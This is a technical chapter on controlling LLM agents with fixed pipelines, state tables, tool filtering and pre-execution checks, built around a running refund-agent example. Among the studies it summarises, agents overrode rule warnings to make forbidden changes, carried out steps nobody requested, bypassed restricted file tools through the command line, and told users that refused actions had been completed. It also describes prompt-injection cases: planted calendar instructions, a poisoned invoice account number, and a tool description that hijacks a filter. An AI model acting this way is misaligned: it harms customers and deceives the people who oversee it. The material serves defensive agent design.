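Pipelines can also involve much more judgement than this. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that assigns Chinese customs codes to products. A model first lists the product's attributes, and a search finds about forty candidate headings. The model cuts these to ten, code loads the legal notes for the remaining chapters, and the model then cuts the ten to three. It then picks a six-digit code, and a last stage scores the result and cites the notes.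 The notes can overrule an obvious answer. For example, plastic filament made of polylactic acid belongs under a heading for its form, not its material.

The fixed order ensures that the model receives the relevant notes before it chooses a code. Still, the pipeline's first choice of six-digit code was right for only 64.2% of products in a test set, though some of the test set's own answers may be wrong. If the search misses the right heading, no later stage can recover it, because the pipeline never repeats the search.

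### A plan the model writes once

A developer who can't predict the sequence can have the model write it before any tool runs. The model uses the request and the tool catalogue to write a complete plan, which code then carries out unchanged. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that has to email today's schedule to the user's boss. Its plan contains two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email to the boss's address.

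Suppose a calendar entry contains a planted instruction to forward private files to a stranger. The model wrote the plan before it saw the entry, and the program runs only the calls in the plan, so the instruction can't add a call. It can still change the text of the email, because that text comes from the calendar.

A system called CaMeL separates the two jobs more strictly. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it, one model writes the plan as a Python program, and a second model processes the untrusted data but can't influence which tools run.

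Even then, an attacker may not need to add a tool call. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an invoice that contains the attacker's bank account number. The agent follows the right plan, reads the invoice and pays it, but the money goes to the attacker. The paper's system can block this by labelling each value according to how far its source can be trusted, then rejecting any plan that would pass a low-trust value to a sensitive tool.

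In a test on 97 tasks with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, 4 of 949 attacks succeeded when the plan was fixed but there were no trust labels. With labels, no attacks succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Many legitimate tasks need outside data in a sensitive call, such as the amount on a real invoice, and the labels blocked those calls too.

A plan may also contain branches, and untrusted text can influence which one runs. If the refund plan pays whenever the second model classifies an item as broken on arrival, a misleading note can trigger the payment, but it can't trigger a call that no branch contains.

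For the refund agent, the more serious problem is that the customer's message is untrusted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a frozen plan doesn't protect against instructions in the request it is based on. If the model reads the customer's message and then writes the plan, a customer can ask it to leave out `check_policy`. To prevent this, the shop would have to base the plan on its own instructions and treat the message as data, or write the pipeline itself.

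Freezing the plan also doesn't make it correct. If the plan is wrong, the program still carries it out exactly as written, as Qi and colleagues note. Two identical requests can also produce different plans.

### Workflows from earlier runs

Companies that handle the same kinds of requests thousands of times can let an agent find a sequence of tools that works and then store it as code. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes how a Microsoft team does this for faults in its cloud network.

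An agent investigates each new kind of fault, but a person must approve any change it proposes. After a successful run, a program extracts the tool calls in order, the conditions at each branch and the details that vary, such as device names. Once there have been at least ten successful runs and at least 90% of them used the same sequence of actions, the steps become fixed and the model only interprets or classifies information within them. After at least 50 more, if the model's classifications have been at least 99% consistent, rules replace it entirely and a person reviews the result. If the workflow later fails, the system automatically returns some of the work to the model.

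Over eight months, the share of runs that used no model rose from zero to about 45%. Another 30% called the model only at certain steps, and an agent still ran the remaining 25%. The cost per fault fell by more than 70% while the number of faults roughly doubled.

The change in the mix of runs could explain nearly all of that saving. Malik puts the cost of a partly fixed run at about a tenth of a full agent run, so the new mix should cost 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.1, or about 28% of the original. But there was no comparison group, and cheaper models or easier faults could also have lowered the cost.

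Malik also rates the three kinds of run as about 50%, 90% and 100% deterministic. The paper reports no measurements to support the first two figures, but its claim that reproducibility improves at each stage relies on them.

Runs can also meet the consistency requirement while all making the same mistake. If the shop counted a refund as successful whenever the customer stopped complaining, ten runs that skipped `check_policy` would all qualify, and the sequence fixed in code would always skip it.

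In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) have a model write the workflow's code from a specification, without agent runs. The code must pass security, syntax, execution and accuracy checks before use. The method produced correct programs for 384 of 400 tasks that required the right function call. Writing each program took 9,600 tokens, while asking the model directly took 552 per request, so the program used fewer tokens overall after about 17 requests.

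The researchers describe the 384 programs as 100% reliable. These are the ones that had already answered correctly in the accuracy check, and deterministic code gives the same answers when rerun on the same inputs, so the figure doesn't measure how the programs would handle new kinds of input.

The second test measured how well a pipeline can handle language without a model. On 5,680 invoices, code that relied only on text patterns extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly. A fixed pipeline that called a model to read each field extracted 80.0% correctly, the same as asking the model directly.

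### The COBOL comparison

*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) tests the effect of changing only whether code or a language model controls the sequence, which none of the earlier results shows. The systems it compares translate programs from COBOL, an old language that many banks and governments still use, into Python. The programs came from a standard test suite and averaged about 1,200 lines.

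The two versions used the same prompts, tools and models. In one, code fixed the order of editing, validation and testing and decided when to retry. In the other, the model chose the tools, their order, how to respond to failures and when to stop.

| Model | Who controls the sequence | Test results matched, average run | Test results matched, poor run | Runs that pass every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
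| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 96.6% | 95.9% | 90.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | 96.4% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Code | 96.9% | 96.2% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Model | 96.4% | 95.8% | 93.7% |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Code | 96.1% | 95.1% | 87.2% |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Model | 95.8% | 94.1% | 90.6% |

Code control matched slightly more test results, both on average (by at most half a percentage point) and in poor runs, meaning those at the 5th percentile of a program's repeated runs. But model control passed every test more often with all three models, by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points.

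The paper's abstract mentions the accuracy, the poor runs and the lower cost, but leaves out the higher success rate under model control, which the results section reports. Someone who read only the abstract would conclude that fixed control does not reduce quality.

Both results can be true because runs failed less often under model control but missed more tests when they did fail. If every successful run matched all its tests, a failed run with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max missed, on average, about 34% of its tests under code control and 57% under model control.

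Model control also used up to 3.5 times as many tokens as code control. For programs that process files in sequence, a successful translation cost more than $140 under model control and about $40 under code control. The extra tokens may explain some of the higher success rate, since the two versions didn't have the same token budget.

The results suggest that using the savings to rerun the fixed pipeline wherever the tests fail would recover few programs. Poor runs scored only about one point below average, so most failures probably occurred on the same programs each time.

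All of these differences are uncertain. Lwin and Kumar say they ran each program N times but never give N, and they report no significance tests or confidence intervals. If N were one, a gap of 1.6 points would be about six programs. But each difference has the same direction in all three models, which makes it less likely that chance alone explains them.

The paper's summary of test results also contains errors. Its rows add up to 9,084 passes for code control, but the stated total is 9,006. In most categories, the translations have more tests than the original programs they were compared with. These discrepancies are a reason to wait for a replication before relying on differences of a few points, though they don't show that the main figures are wrong.

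### Where fixed control helps and where it hurts

Two other comparisons favour fixed control more clearly, at least on average. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared a script with an agent for downloading 69 patients' medical reports from a laboratory's website. The script was 98.9% accurate and took 16 seconds per patient, while the agent was 96.5% accurate and took 207 seconds. The script cost about a sixth as much per report. The agent used a small, older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the site's layout was stable, which suits a script.

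Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, compared the two approaches on 19 tasks with one model, DeepSeek-V3.1. They found that hand-written workflows were generally cheaper and more accurate than an agent with the same tools, but the results varied widely:

| Task | Fixed workflow | Agent | One model call, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about financial reports | 75% | 32% | 62% |
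| Work with medical records | 87% | 69% | 0% |
| Working out dates | 84% | 93% | 52% |
| Questions about a small table | 63% | 72% | 93% |

On the small-table task, a single model call beat both the workflow and the agent. Splitting a simple question into steps made the answers worse, even when code ran the steps in the correct order. The workflows also had an advantage because the researchers had tuned them by hand on practice examples.

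### Is model control a category error?

Qi and colleagues argue that letting a model control the sequence is a category error that better models won't fix. They divide a task into two kinds of work. Looping, branching, ordering steps and handling errors must happen exactly as specified, which a programming language guarantees. Summarising a page or judging a complaint has no single correct output, and models are useful for this kind of work. Because a model samples every decision, a stronger one can make skipped steps rarer but can't rule them out.

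The argument is right that code can guarantee a required order, such as a policy check before every payment, and a prompt can't. But running every required step doesn't make the result correct. In the COBOL study, fixed control ensured that every required step ran, yet fewer runs passed all their tests.

One possible reason is that Qi and colleagues were wrong to assign error handling to code. Retrying after a timeout can follow a rule, but deciding how to repair a translated program that fails a test takes judgement. When the model had control, it could change its approach after seeing the failure, whereas the fixed version followed a set policy. Lwin and Kumar didn't test this explanation, and the larger token use is another possible one.

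Qi and colleagues allow the model some influence over the sequence. Their program can prompt the model to choose the next stage from a permitted set and then branch on its answer, much like a state machine. The branch runs exactly as written, but the model's answer is still sampled. Qi and colleagues limit their claim to tasks with a known structure and accept that open-ended research may benefit from model control.

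Their agent for operating a computer completed 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps using Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 72.1% within 100 steps for the same model on a public leaderboard. This is suggestive but not a controlled test, and the two set-ups may differ in much more than whether code or the model controls the loop.

### Requests nobody planned for

A fixed pipeline can only handle the cases its developers thought of. Suppose a customer writes that the kettle arrived broken and she wants a replacement rather than a refund. The refund pipeline has no step for replacements. If `read_message` can return "other", the case goes to a person. If the only options are "refund" and "question", the model may choose "refund", and the shop will send her money she didn't ask for. An agent might have noticed that she didn't want a refund and asked her about it, though the evidence on how agents respond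 to such signals gives little confidence that it would.

Developers can plan for this by letting code decline a case. Kumar and colleagues have a model generate functions that return no answer when they don't recognise the input, and the program then falls back on the model. They keep a function only if it rarely gives a wrong answer instead of declining, because the program can't recover from an undetected error.

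The systems that a fixed workflow depends on can also change after developers have finished it. In Malik's system, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and a fixed workflow could no longer read it. The workflow failed visibly, so the system returned that step to a model until enough clean runs had shown that a new fixed version was safe. If the old code had read the wrong number from the new format without failing, nothing would have triggered the switch.

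### The same mistake every time

A mistake in a coded rule gives the wrong result in every case the mistake affects. Suppose a shop accepts returns for up to fourteen days, but a programmer writes `days < 14` instead of `days <= 14`. The code will wrongly refuse a refund to every customer who writes on the fourteenth day. If 3% of requests arrive on the fourteenth day, the shop will get 300 of every 10,000 cases wrong.

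An agent that misjudged 3% of requests at random would make as many mistakes as the faulty rule, but a customer who wrote again would probably get the right answer. Under the rule, she would get the same refusal each time, so neither a vote across repeated runs nor a consistency test would expose the mistake.

The same regularity makes the fault easier to find and fix. One test with a fourteen-day-old order always exposes it, while a single test would reveal the random agent's error only 3% of the time. Once the programmer corrects the rule, the shop can search its records for everyone it wrongly refused.

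But someone has to think of the right test. In the study by Trooskens and colleagues, the 16 faulty programs passed the security, syntax and execution checks, and only a comparison with known answers caught them. Tests generated from earlier runs can miss faults in those runs. Malik's system generates its tests from successful runs, so if those runs skipped the policy check, the tests wouldn't require one either. The person who reviews the final code would have to notice that the check was missing.

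An example in the Compiled AI paper shows how easily a check can be left out of code. The example automates insurance approval for a group of diabetes and weight-loss drugs. The specification says that a patient's body mass index (BMI) must be between 10 and 100, but the main code printed beside it checks only the range of a blood-sugar value. Unless the step that reads the patient's notes checks the BMI separately, a BMI of 27.0 misread as 270 would exceed the threshold of 30. Every time the model made that mistake, the code would approve the drug for any patient who had already tried the required alternatives.

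## Limiting which tools the model can choose at each step

Developers can combine a fixed pipeline with an agent by letting the model choose only among the tools that code makes available at each step. A fixed pipeline alone has no step for a customer who wants a replacement kettle, and an agent with all five tools can pay her before it checks the policy.

### A state table for refunds

A state machine is a list of the situations a run can be in, with the tools available in each and the events that move the run to another. The refund agent's could look like this:

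| State | Tools the model may call | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| New request | `find_order` | The search returns an order with the customer's email address: go to Order found |
| Order found | `find_order`, `check_policy` | The check approves: go to Approved. It refuses: go to Ready to reply |
| Approved | `issue_refund` | The program sends the payment request: go to Payment sent |
| Payment sent | None | The payment service confirms: go to Ready to reply |
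| Ready to reply | `send_email` | The email goes out: go to Replied |
| Replied | `close_ticket` | The ticket closes: go to Closed |
| Closed | None | Nothing |

In the first two states, the model can also ask the customer a question or pass the case to a person. The program stores the state and changes it only when something happens in the shop's systems, so the model can't move the case to Approved by writing that the policy covers the kettle.

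The run leaves the Approved state as soon as the program sends the payment request. If it waited for a confirmation, a lost reply would leave `issue_refund` available, and the agent could pay twice. But if the request itself is lost, the customer stays unpaid until a person looks into it.

The table doesn't check whether the agent has the right order. If the customer has bought two kettles, the agent can look up the wrong order, get the refund approved and issue it without breaking any rule.

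Removing a tool also doesn't make the remaining choice a good one. Suppose that after `find_order` the model gives `issue_refund` a probability of 0.85, `check_policy` 0.10 and a second `find_order` 0.05. If code blocks the refund and the other two keep their relative probabilities, then

P(tool, given the permitted set) = P(tool) / (sum of P over the permitted tools)

The probability of the policy check rises to 0.67 and that of the repeated search to 0.33. The agent can no longer pay too early, but in a third of runs it searches again for an order it already has.

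Developers can block a tool as the model writes its name, or leave its definition out of the catalogue. Leaving it out changes the context, which changes the score of every other tool. Either way, the program should check the state again before executing a call, because a model can write the name of a tool it saw earlier in the conversation.

### Valid names and forced calls

Software can block a tool name through constrained decoding. Before the model generates each token, the software sets the probability of every token that would break a required format to zero and rescales the rest. If the format lists the permitted tool names and the type of each argument, the call will have a valid name and format unless the reply reaches its length limit. The model can still choose an unsuitable tool from the list.

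Blocking a tool this way can even make an unsuitable tool more likely. In the earlier example with a sixth tool, `issue_credit`, the model started a tool name with "issue" 60% of the time and chose `issue_credit` 18% of the time. If code blocks `issue_refund`, the probability of starting with "issue" stays at 60%, because "issue" can still lead to a permitted name. The only permitted name that starts that way is now `issue_credit`, so its probability rises to 60%. Rescaling the probabilities of whole names would have given 31%. A developer who blocks one tool should check which permitted tools have names that start the same way.

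A forced call creates a different problem, because the model can't choose to call nothing. Suppose the customer writes that her kettle arrived broken but leaves out the order number, so the agent should ask her for it. If the program forces a call to `find_order`, the model has to fill in the `order_id` field and may invent a number. The shop can avoid this by including "ask the customer" and "pass to a person" among the tools the model can choose from when it must make a call.

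When a state permits only one tool and the program already has the tool's arguments, as with `close_ticket`, the program can run the tool without calling the model. This also works with models that don't support forced tool calls.

### Checking a plan before it runs

A program can also check the model's plan before any tool runs. The model lists the states in its plan and the tool it will call in each, and the program compares the list with the state table. A plan that went straight from `find_order` to `issue_refund` would fail, and the program would prompt the model for another. The result of `check_policy` isn't known until it runs, so the program still has to apply the state table during the run, even when the plan is valid.

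*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) tested how such constraints affect repeated runs of two synthetic tasks, calculating expected losses on 12 loans and classifying 10 contract clauses. Each task had four steps in a fixed order: load, validate, calculate or classify, and report. Two open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B, ran each task 100 times under each set of constraints.

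The first set gave each state exactly one tool and forced the model to call it. Code checked each tool's output and retried failed steps a limited number of times. The model also wrote a plan in its own words, which the program recorded but did not check. The second set added a plan in a required format, which code compared with the permitted steps before the first tool call.

The main measure was the share of runs whose whole record exactly matched the most common record in the group:

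| Task | Model | No constraints | First constraints | With a checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Qwen | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Contract | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Loans | Gemma | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Contract | Gemma | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The first constraints significantly improved one of the four results and worsened two. The remaining change, from 0.91 to 0.93, was too small to distinguish from chance. But the agents completed 97% to 100% of runs correctly with and without these constraints, and the tools, states and outputs already matched almost perfectly in successful runs. The measure mostly reflected differences in how the plans were worded, so two records would not match if one run wrote "load_document" and another wrote "Load Document".

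With a checked plan, three of the four results reached 1.00. According to the paper's abstract, all four did, but Qwen reached only 0.98 on the loans because two runs failed. In both, the model did not call the tool even after retries, although the request required it to.

Much of this improvement comes from a change in what the program recorded. Once a plan passed the check, the program logged a standardised list of states and tools instead of the model's words. Each task had only one permitted sequence, so every valid plan for a task produced the same log entry. Dhage didn't test the new log separately from the check, so the study can't show exactly how much each contributed. However, he had diagnosed wording as almost the only thing that varied, which suggests that the new log accounts for nearly all of the gain. Scoring the earlier runs again without the plan text would have shown how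 much variation remained.

The checked plan used 15% to 17% fewer tokens than the unconstrained agent. Qwen's median run was 14% to 25% faster than without constraints, but Gemma's was 41% to 47% slower. Dhage suggests that Gemma needed more attempts to write a valid plan, though he didn't count them. The token figures barely support this explanation, because adding the plan check to the first constraints raised Gemma's use by only 4% to 5%, compared with 2% to 3% for Qwen. Both models ran on a shared service, which may explain some of the difference in speed.

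Each state had only one tool, so the study doesn't show whether constraints help a model choose between several.

### Shortlists that leave out the right tool

Models choose less accurately from large catalogues, so many systems first filter the catalogue down to a shortlist. The agent then succeeds only if two things go right:

P(right tool chosen) = P(right tool is on the list) × P(model picks it, given that it is on the list)

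Shortening the list usually makes the model more likely to pick the correct tool when it is listed, but makes the list less likely to include that tool. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, measured both probabilities on 120 requests, each with one correct tool among 370. They ranked the tools by how well their descriptions and parameter names matched the words of the request, then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the top-ranked tools. They also trained a small program to choose the list length for each request.

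| Shortlist | Average length | Right tool on the list | Claude picks it when it is there | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one tool | 1.0 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Length varies by request | 2.2 | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always five tools | 5.0 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The fixed list of five gave slightly more correct answers than the shorter, variable lists, a difference of only about two requests. The researchers emphasise that Claude chose more accurately from the variable lists, but that comparison favours them. It counts only requests where the list included the right tool, and the variable lists included it less often on the harder requests.

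This matters most for the 23 requests whose correct tool ranked second to fifth. With a fixed list of five tools, Claude picked the right one 60.9% of the time. The variable lists included the right tool for only 62.3% of these requests. Claude picked it 76.8% of the time when it was listed, so the variable lists led to a correct choice in only about 48% of cases overall.

Claude had to pick exactly one tool, so it always made an error when the right tool wasn't on its list. With lists of five, the filter left out the right tool in 15.8% of all requests, and Claude chose the wrong tool in another 10.9% even though the right one was listed. An agent that could decline to choose might have avoided some of the errors caused by missing tools by asking for more tools. The study didn't test Claude with all 370 tools, so it can't show whether filtering helped.

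In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) compared giving models a full catalogue of 42 tools with giving them a filtered set. In the main test, three open models attempted 119 tasks built from 21 templates, and a small model picked the tools for each task, usually two or three. Filtering cut token use by 38% to 52%, but its effect on success varied. The success rate fell from 85.7% to 82.4% for Qwen3.8-27B, stayed at 86.6% for Gemma-4-26B, and rose from 36.1% to 56.3% for Nemotron-3-Nano. Only Nemotron improved significantly on a score that combined success, tokens and time.

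The filter missed a needed tool in three of the 119 tasks. It did much worse with larger catalogues, because an earlier search step often failed to pass it the needed tools. Its recall, the share of needed tools it found, was 0.65 with 200 tools and 0.44 with 2,000. With recall that low, an agent without a fallback would fail many tasks because the tools it needed would not be among its options.

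The harm from a badly designed fallback can outweigh the benefit of the filter. In a test with 2,000 tools, Rai first let the agent request more tools without limit, and it completed four of ten tasks, taking an average of 223 seconds. He then had the program retry with a search over the whole catalogue and allowed the agent at most two further requests. The agent completed nine of ten tasks and took 16 seconds. This is weak evidence because there were only ten tasks, each run once, and the test doesn't isolate the effect of limiting requests because the catalogue search was added at the same time. An agent that searched the catalogue itself, without a filter, also completed nine tasks, with less than half the tokens.

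Some products filter tools by grouping them. Agentforce, Salesforce's system for building agents, divides them among "subagents". According to the company's guide by Kharrat and van Leuken, a model picks one subagent for each new customer message and then chooses only among that subagent's actions. The guide recommends separating actions that the model might confuse. Grouping makes it easier to choose an action, but if the model picks the wrong subagent, the right action isn't available. Developers can write fixed steps in a separate script for rules that must always hold, such as requiring an identity check. The guide is product documentation and doesn't measure how well this works.

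A filter that uses a model can also be attacked. When Rai added a tool whose description contained an instruction to select it for every task, a general-purpose model acting as the filter shortlisted it in all 39 test tasks. He therefore advises against treating a filter's output as permission to run a tool. For the refund agent, a relevance filter could reasonably hide a weather tool, but the state table should determine whether `issue_refund` may run.

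### Selecting tools by what they need and produce

Filters that compare wording can also let through a tool that is relevant to the request but useless at the current step. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) proposes describing each tool by the information it needs and the information it produces. Code then searches for the shortest chain of tools that leads from what the agent already knows to the goal, and shows the model only the first tool in that chain. To move a dentist appointment, the agent needs the event's identifier, so it first sees only `search_events`. Once it has the identifier, it sees only `update_event`. It never sees `delete_event`, even though that tool also works on calendars.

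On 102 synthetic tasks with 100 tools, this method reduced token use by about 90% compared with showing every tool. But when the model sees a single tool, code has already made the choice, and the model only fills in the arguments. The result therefore depends on how accurately the developer described the tools, and accurate descriptions are easier to write for a synthetic test than for a real shop.

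If the refund agent's description of `issue_refund` lists only an order as a requirement, the shortest route to a refund is `find_order` followed by `issue_refund`, which skips the policy check. To prevent this, the developer has to list the policy result as a requirement too.

Even that isn't enough, because the method tracks only whether a value is known. A policy result of "not covered" would still make `issue_refund` available. The developer could instead require an approval that exists only if the shop accepts the return. But if the shop refused, the approval would still be missing, and the search would keep proposing `check_policy`. The program would then need a rule that changes the goal from paying the customer to explaining the refusal.

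### Enforcing the recorded state

A program that tracks the state of a task can show it to the model, give the model the conclusions that follow from it, or reject tool calls that violate it. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared these options in simulated purchasing projects. Over 44 turns, a user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned others that were already finished. The agent had to carry out each valid request exactly once and refuse the rest, and a single mistake made the whole project a failure.

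These are the success rates for projects with ten steps, with 128 projects in each cell:

| What the agent had | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| An accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| An instruction for the current request | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| The instruction, plus code that refused violations | 98% | 95% | 98% |

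A correct checklist helped surprisingly little. In one case, the agent wrote that the checklist marked a step as done, then repeated the step. Enforcement worked much better than instruction for the models without reasoning, but the difference was not statistically significant for those with reasoning.

The high scores in the last row mostly reflect the quality of the code's record. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a program with no memory that attempted every request would score 99% to 100% with the same enforcement code. Most of the remaining failures were steps the agent had left out, which enforcement can't prevent because it can only block wrong actions.

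The result partly carried over to τ²-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. Code that refused calls that broke the airline's rules raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. When the code only gave a warning, which the agent could override by repeating the call, the success rate was 49%. The agent overrode the warning eight times to make changes the rules forbade, once cancelling a booking as a "goodwill gesture". Enforcement made no difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted forbidden calls. The researchers had corrected two of the rules after comparing them with the benchmark's solutions, which may have helped slightly.

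A call can also follow every rule without being something the user asked for. In a version of the purchasing test with real tools, Qwen3.6-35B was sometimes asked for a blocked step and carried out the missing earlier steps itself. The code permitted each call because the state was correct at that moment. If a customer asked only whether the policy covered her kettle, the refund agent could similarly call `check_policy`, reach Approved and pay her. When Zhang and colleagues also refused any step the user hadn't requested, these errors disappeared, and success rose from 88% to 96% on 50 projects, though that increase could be due to chance.

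The agent also needs to know about a refusal before it replies. In one set of runs, the program reported refusals only on the next turn, and the agent's messages to the user made 70 of 86 refused actions look completed. When the program reported refusals in the same turn, this never happened. With same-turn reporting, the shop's agent could email the customer to explain why there is no refund instead of promising one.

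### When the record is wrong

Enforcement can do harm if the recorded state is wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested this by introducing errors into the record the code relied on. The success rate fell from 98% to 72% with an average of 0.84 errors per project, to 41% with about two, and to 6% with about 6.5. In twelve projects, the only error was a step wrongly marked as done, and all twelve failed. The agent usually obeyed the false instruction and skipped the step, so there was no refused call to alert anyone. If the shop's program wrongly recorded order 4417 as refunded, the agent would tell the customer she already had her money.

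The program can repair many of these errors if it also keeps a log of completed actions. Rebuilding the list of finished steps from that log would have restored the correct decision at 409 of the 417 points where an error had changed it. The program can't use the log to restore a missing rule, such as the requirement that a policy check come before a refund.

The code also needs to know which step a message refers to, and in these tests a model decided that. The model was right every time when requests used the test's standard wording, and about 97.7% of the time after another model reworded them. That small drop reduced success under enforcement from 100% to 78%, because one misread message could fail a whole project. Success did not change significantly for agents that had only the conversation or the checklist.

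On PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent recognises from free text when a planned action is due, enforcement made one model perform worse than it did with no help. Qwen3.6-35B scored 63% with only the conversation, 72% with the record on display, and 55% when code enforced a model's judgement of what was due. That code refused about 22 actions per run, and 17 of those actions were correct. The shop would face the same risk if it blocked `issue_refund` whenever a model judged that the customer wanted a replacement. The shop's records show whether the policy check approved order 4417, but the model has to infer what the customer wants from her message. If the model misreads it, the code will block a refund that she asked for and the shop owes her.

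## Checking a proposed call before it takes effect

A state table controls when the refund agent may call `issue_refund`, but the model still writes the order number, the amount and the reason. The program can check all three before it issues the refund.

Srinivasan (2026), in *Methodology for Selecting and Composing Runtime Architecture Patterns for Production LLM Agents*, divides checking a proposed call into four parts. A proposer, usually the model, suggests an action, and a verifier checks it. A commit step then carries out the action if it passes, or a reject signal goes back if it fails. Srinivasan argues that the strength of this boundary between proposal and action matters more as models become more consistent. The support for this claim is a simplified mathematical model and five worked examples, not measured failure rates. According to *Production Agent Architecture Methodology*,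 a summary of the paper, widely used agent frameworks often leave the boundary implicit. A developer who accepts the defaults may therefore never have decided when a proposal becomes an action.

### One refund, five checks

Suppose the model proposes `issue_refund` with order 4417, £40 and the reason "arrived broken". The program runs these checks in order:

| Check | What has to be true | What happens if it isn't |
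|---|---|---|
| Valid format | Every field is present and the amount is a positive number | The model receives an error that names the field |
| Existing order | The order number is in the shop's records | The model asks the customer for the number |
| Preconditions | The courier has delivered the order, and `check_policy` approved that same order | The model runs the missing check or explains the refusal |
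| Authority | The amount is no more than the customer paid, and no more than the agent's limit of £100 | The case goes to a person |
| Not already executed | The records show no refund for this order, either paid or in progress | The model tells the customer about the earlier refund |

The format check comes first because, unlike the later checks, it doesn't require looking up the order's record. If all five checks pass, the program records the refund as in progress and then sends the payment request.

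The format check uses a schema, a machine-readable description of the permitted fields, types and ranges. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) describes a server that checks every call this way before it contacts a laboratory instrument. The server blocks invalid calls and sends the agent an error identifying the faulty field and the limit it broke. The paper calls this "bounded execution" rather than safety.

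Calls can also be valid individually but wrong together. *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026) describes a materials-research workflow that loads a dataset and then trains a model on specified columns. Both calls have a valid format, but the dataset may not contain those columns. The paper proposes checking the whole sequence, including how the steps depend on each other, before any of it runs. The refund agent needs the same kind of check, because it could get approval from `check_policy` for order 4471 and then call `issue_refund` on order 4417.

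In the design proposed by Strickland and colleagues, the system usually asks the user a question when a check fails. If an order number is missing, for example, it asks "Which order is this about?" instead of guessing. Every call must also go through the schema to be executed. Strickland and colleagues reviewed 20 systems and found only two that combined strong checks with free conversation: OpenAI's tool calling in strict mode and Microsoft's Copilot Studio with Power Automate. Language models scored the systems on their designs, not on how often they made mistakes. The proposed design has not yet been tested.

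An agent can bypass the checks on one tool if another tool lets it do the same thing. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) examined Deep Agents, an agent system whose rules restricted the file tools but left the same files accessible from the command line. An approval step closed that route. Similarly, if the refund agent had a command-line tool and the shop's payment credentials, it could pay a customer without calling `issue_refund`.

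The model can also get around a limit by accident. If the shop allows partial refunds and the program rejects one of £120, the model may propose two of £60, each within the limit. The program therefore has to apply the limit to the total refunded on the order.

### Valid, but for the wrong customer

Suppose the agent proposes the £95 refund for order 4471, the stranger's coffee machine. The call passes all five checks, so the shop pays the stranger. The format is valid, the order exists, the courier has delivered it, and the policy check approved the refund. The amount is below £100 and matches what the machine's owner paid, and nobody has refunded the order before.

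The checks compared the proposal with the shop's records but not with the identity of the person who asked for the money. A sixth check could compare email addresses, as the fixed pipeline does. The program can also supply the customer's identity itself, so that the model never handles it. *HEPTAPOD* (2025), a system for particle physics, separates the fields an agent fills in from those the program supplies and hides from the model. In the same way, the shop could attach the account number from the customer's login and search only that account's orders.

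Some errors would still pass, such as a refund for the wrong one of two kettles the customer bought. The customer may also falsely claim that a kettle is broken, and the shop's records would look the same as for an honest request.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) tests agents on pairs of situations like this last one. In one situation a claim is true and in the other it is false, but the agent that acts on it has identical inputs. The paper measures two rates:

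false-claim rate = P(action | the claim is false)

true-claim rate = P(action | the claim is true)

If true and false claims give the checks identical inputs, the checks must block both at the same rate, apart from random variation. A shop whose checks blocked 30% of false claims about broken kettles would also block 30% of true ones. To tell them apart, the shop needs new evidence, such as a photograph.

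The paper also records these rates separately for the calls the model proposes and the calls the program carries out. A shop that logged only the refunds it paid couldn't tell whether the model had stopped proposing wrong ones or the program was blocking them.

*El Agente Gráfico* (2026) distinguishes three levels of validity in scientific work by agents. The data can fit the schema, the run can follow a checkable procedure, and the evidence can answer the research question. A schema check establishes only the first. For a refund, the third level would be whether the shop owes the customer that amount, which can't be determined from the call alone.

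### Making a repeated call harmless

The fifth check doesn't prevent every double payment. If the customer sends two messages, two runs may look for an earlier refund at the same moment, find none and both pay. The program can prevent this by looking for a refund and recording the new one in a single database operation, which only one of the runs can complete.

The payment service may also receive the same request twice, so the program attaches a unique identifier, often called an idempotency key, to the request. The service stores the key with the result of the first request. If the same key arrives again, the service returns that result instead of paying again. This works even when the agent can't tell a slow request from a lost one, because the service checks for duplicates itself.

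The program has to build the key from facts that don't change between attempts. It should leave out the time of the attempt and the model's wording of the reason, since both can change on a retry. `refund-4417` works if each order can have only one refund. But if order 4417 contained two kettles that broke a week apart, that key would be too broad and would block the second refund even though the shop owed it, so the key should also identify the individual item.

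The protection lasts only as long as the service keeps the key. If the service deletes keys after a day, a retry on the third day will repeat the payment unless the shop's own records prevent it.

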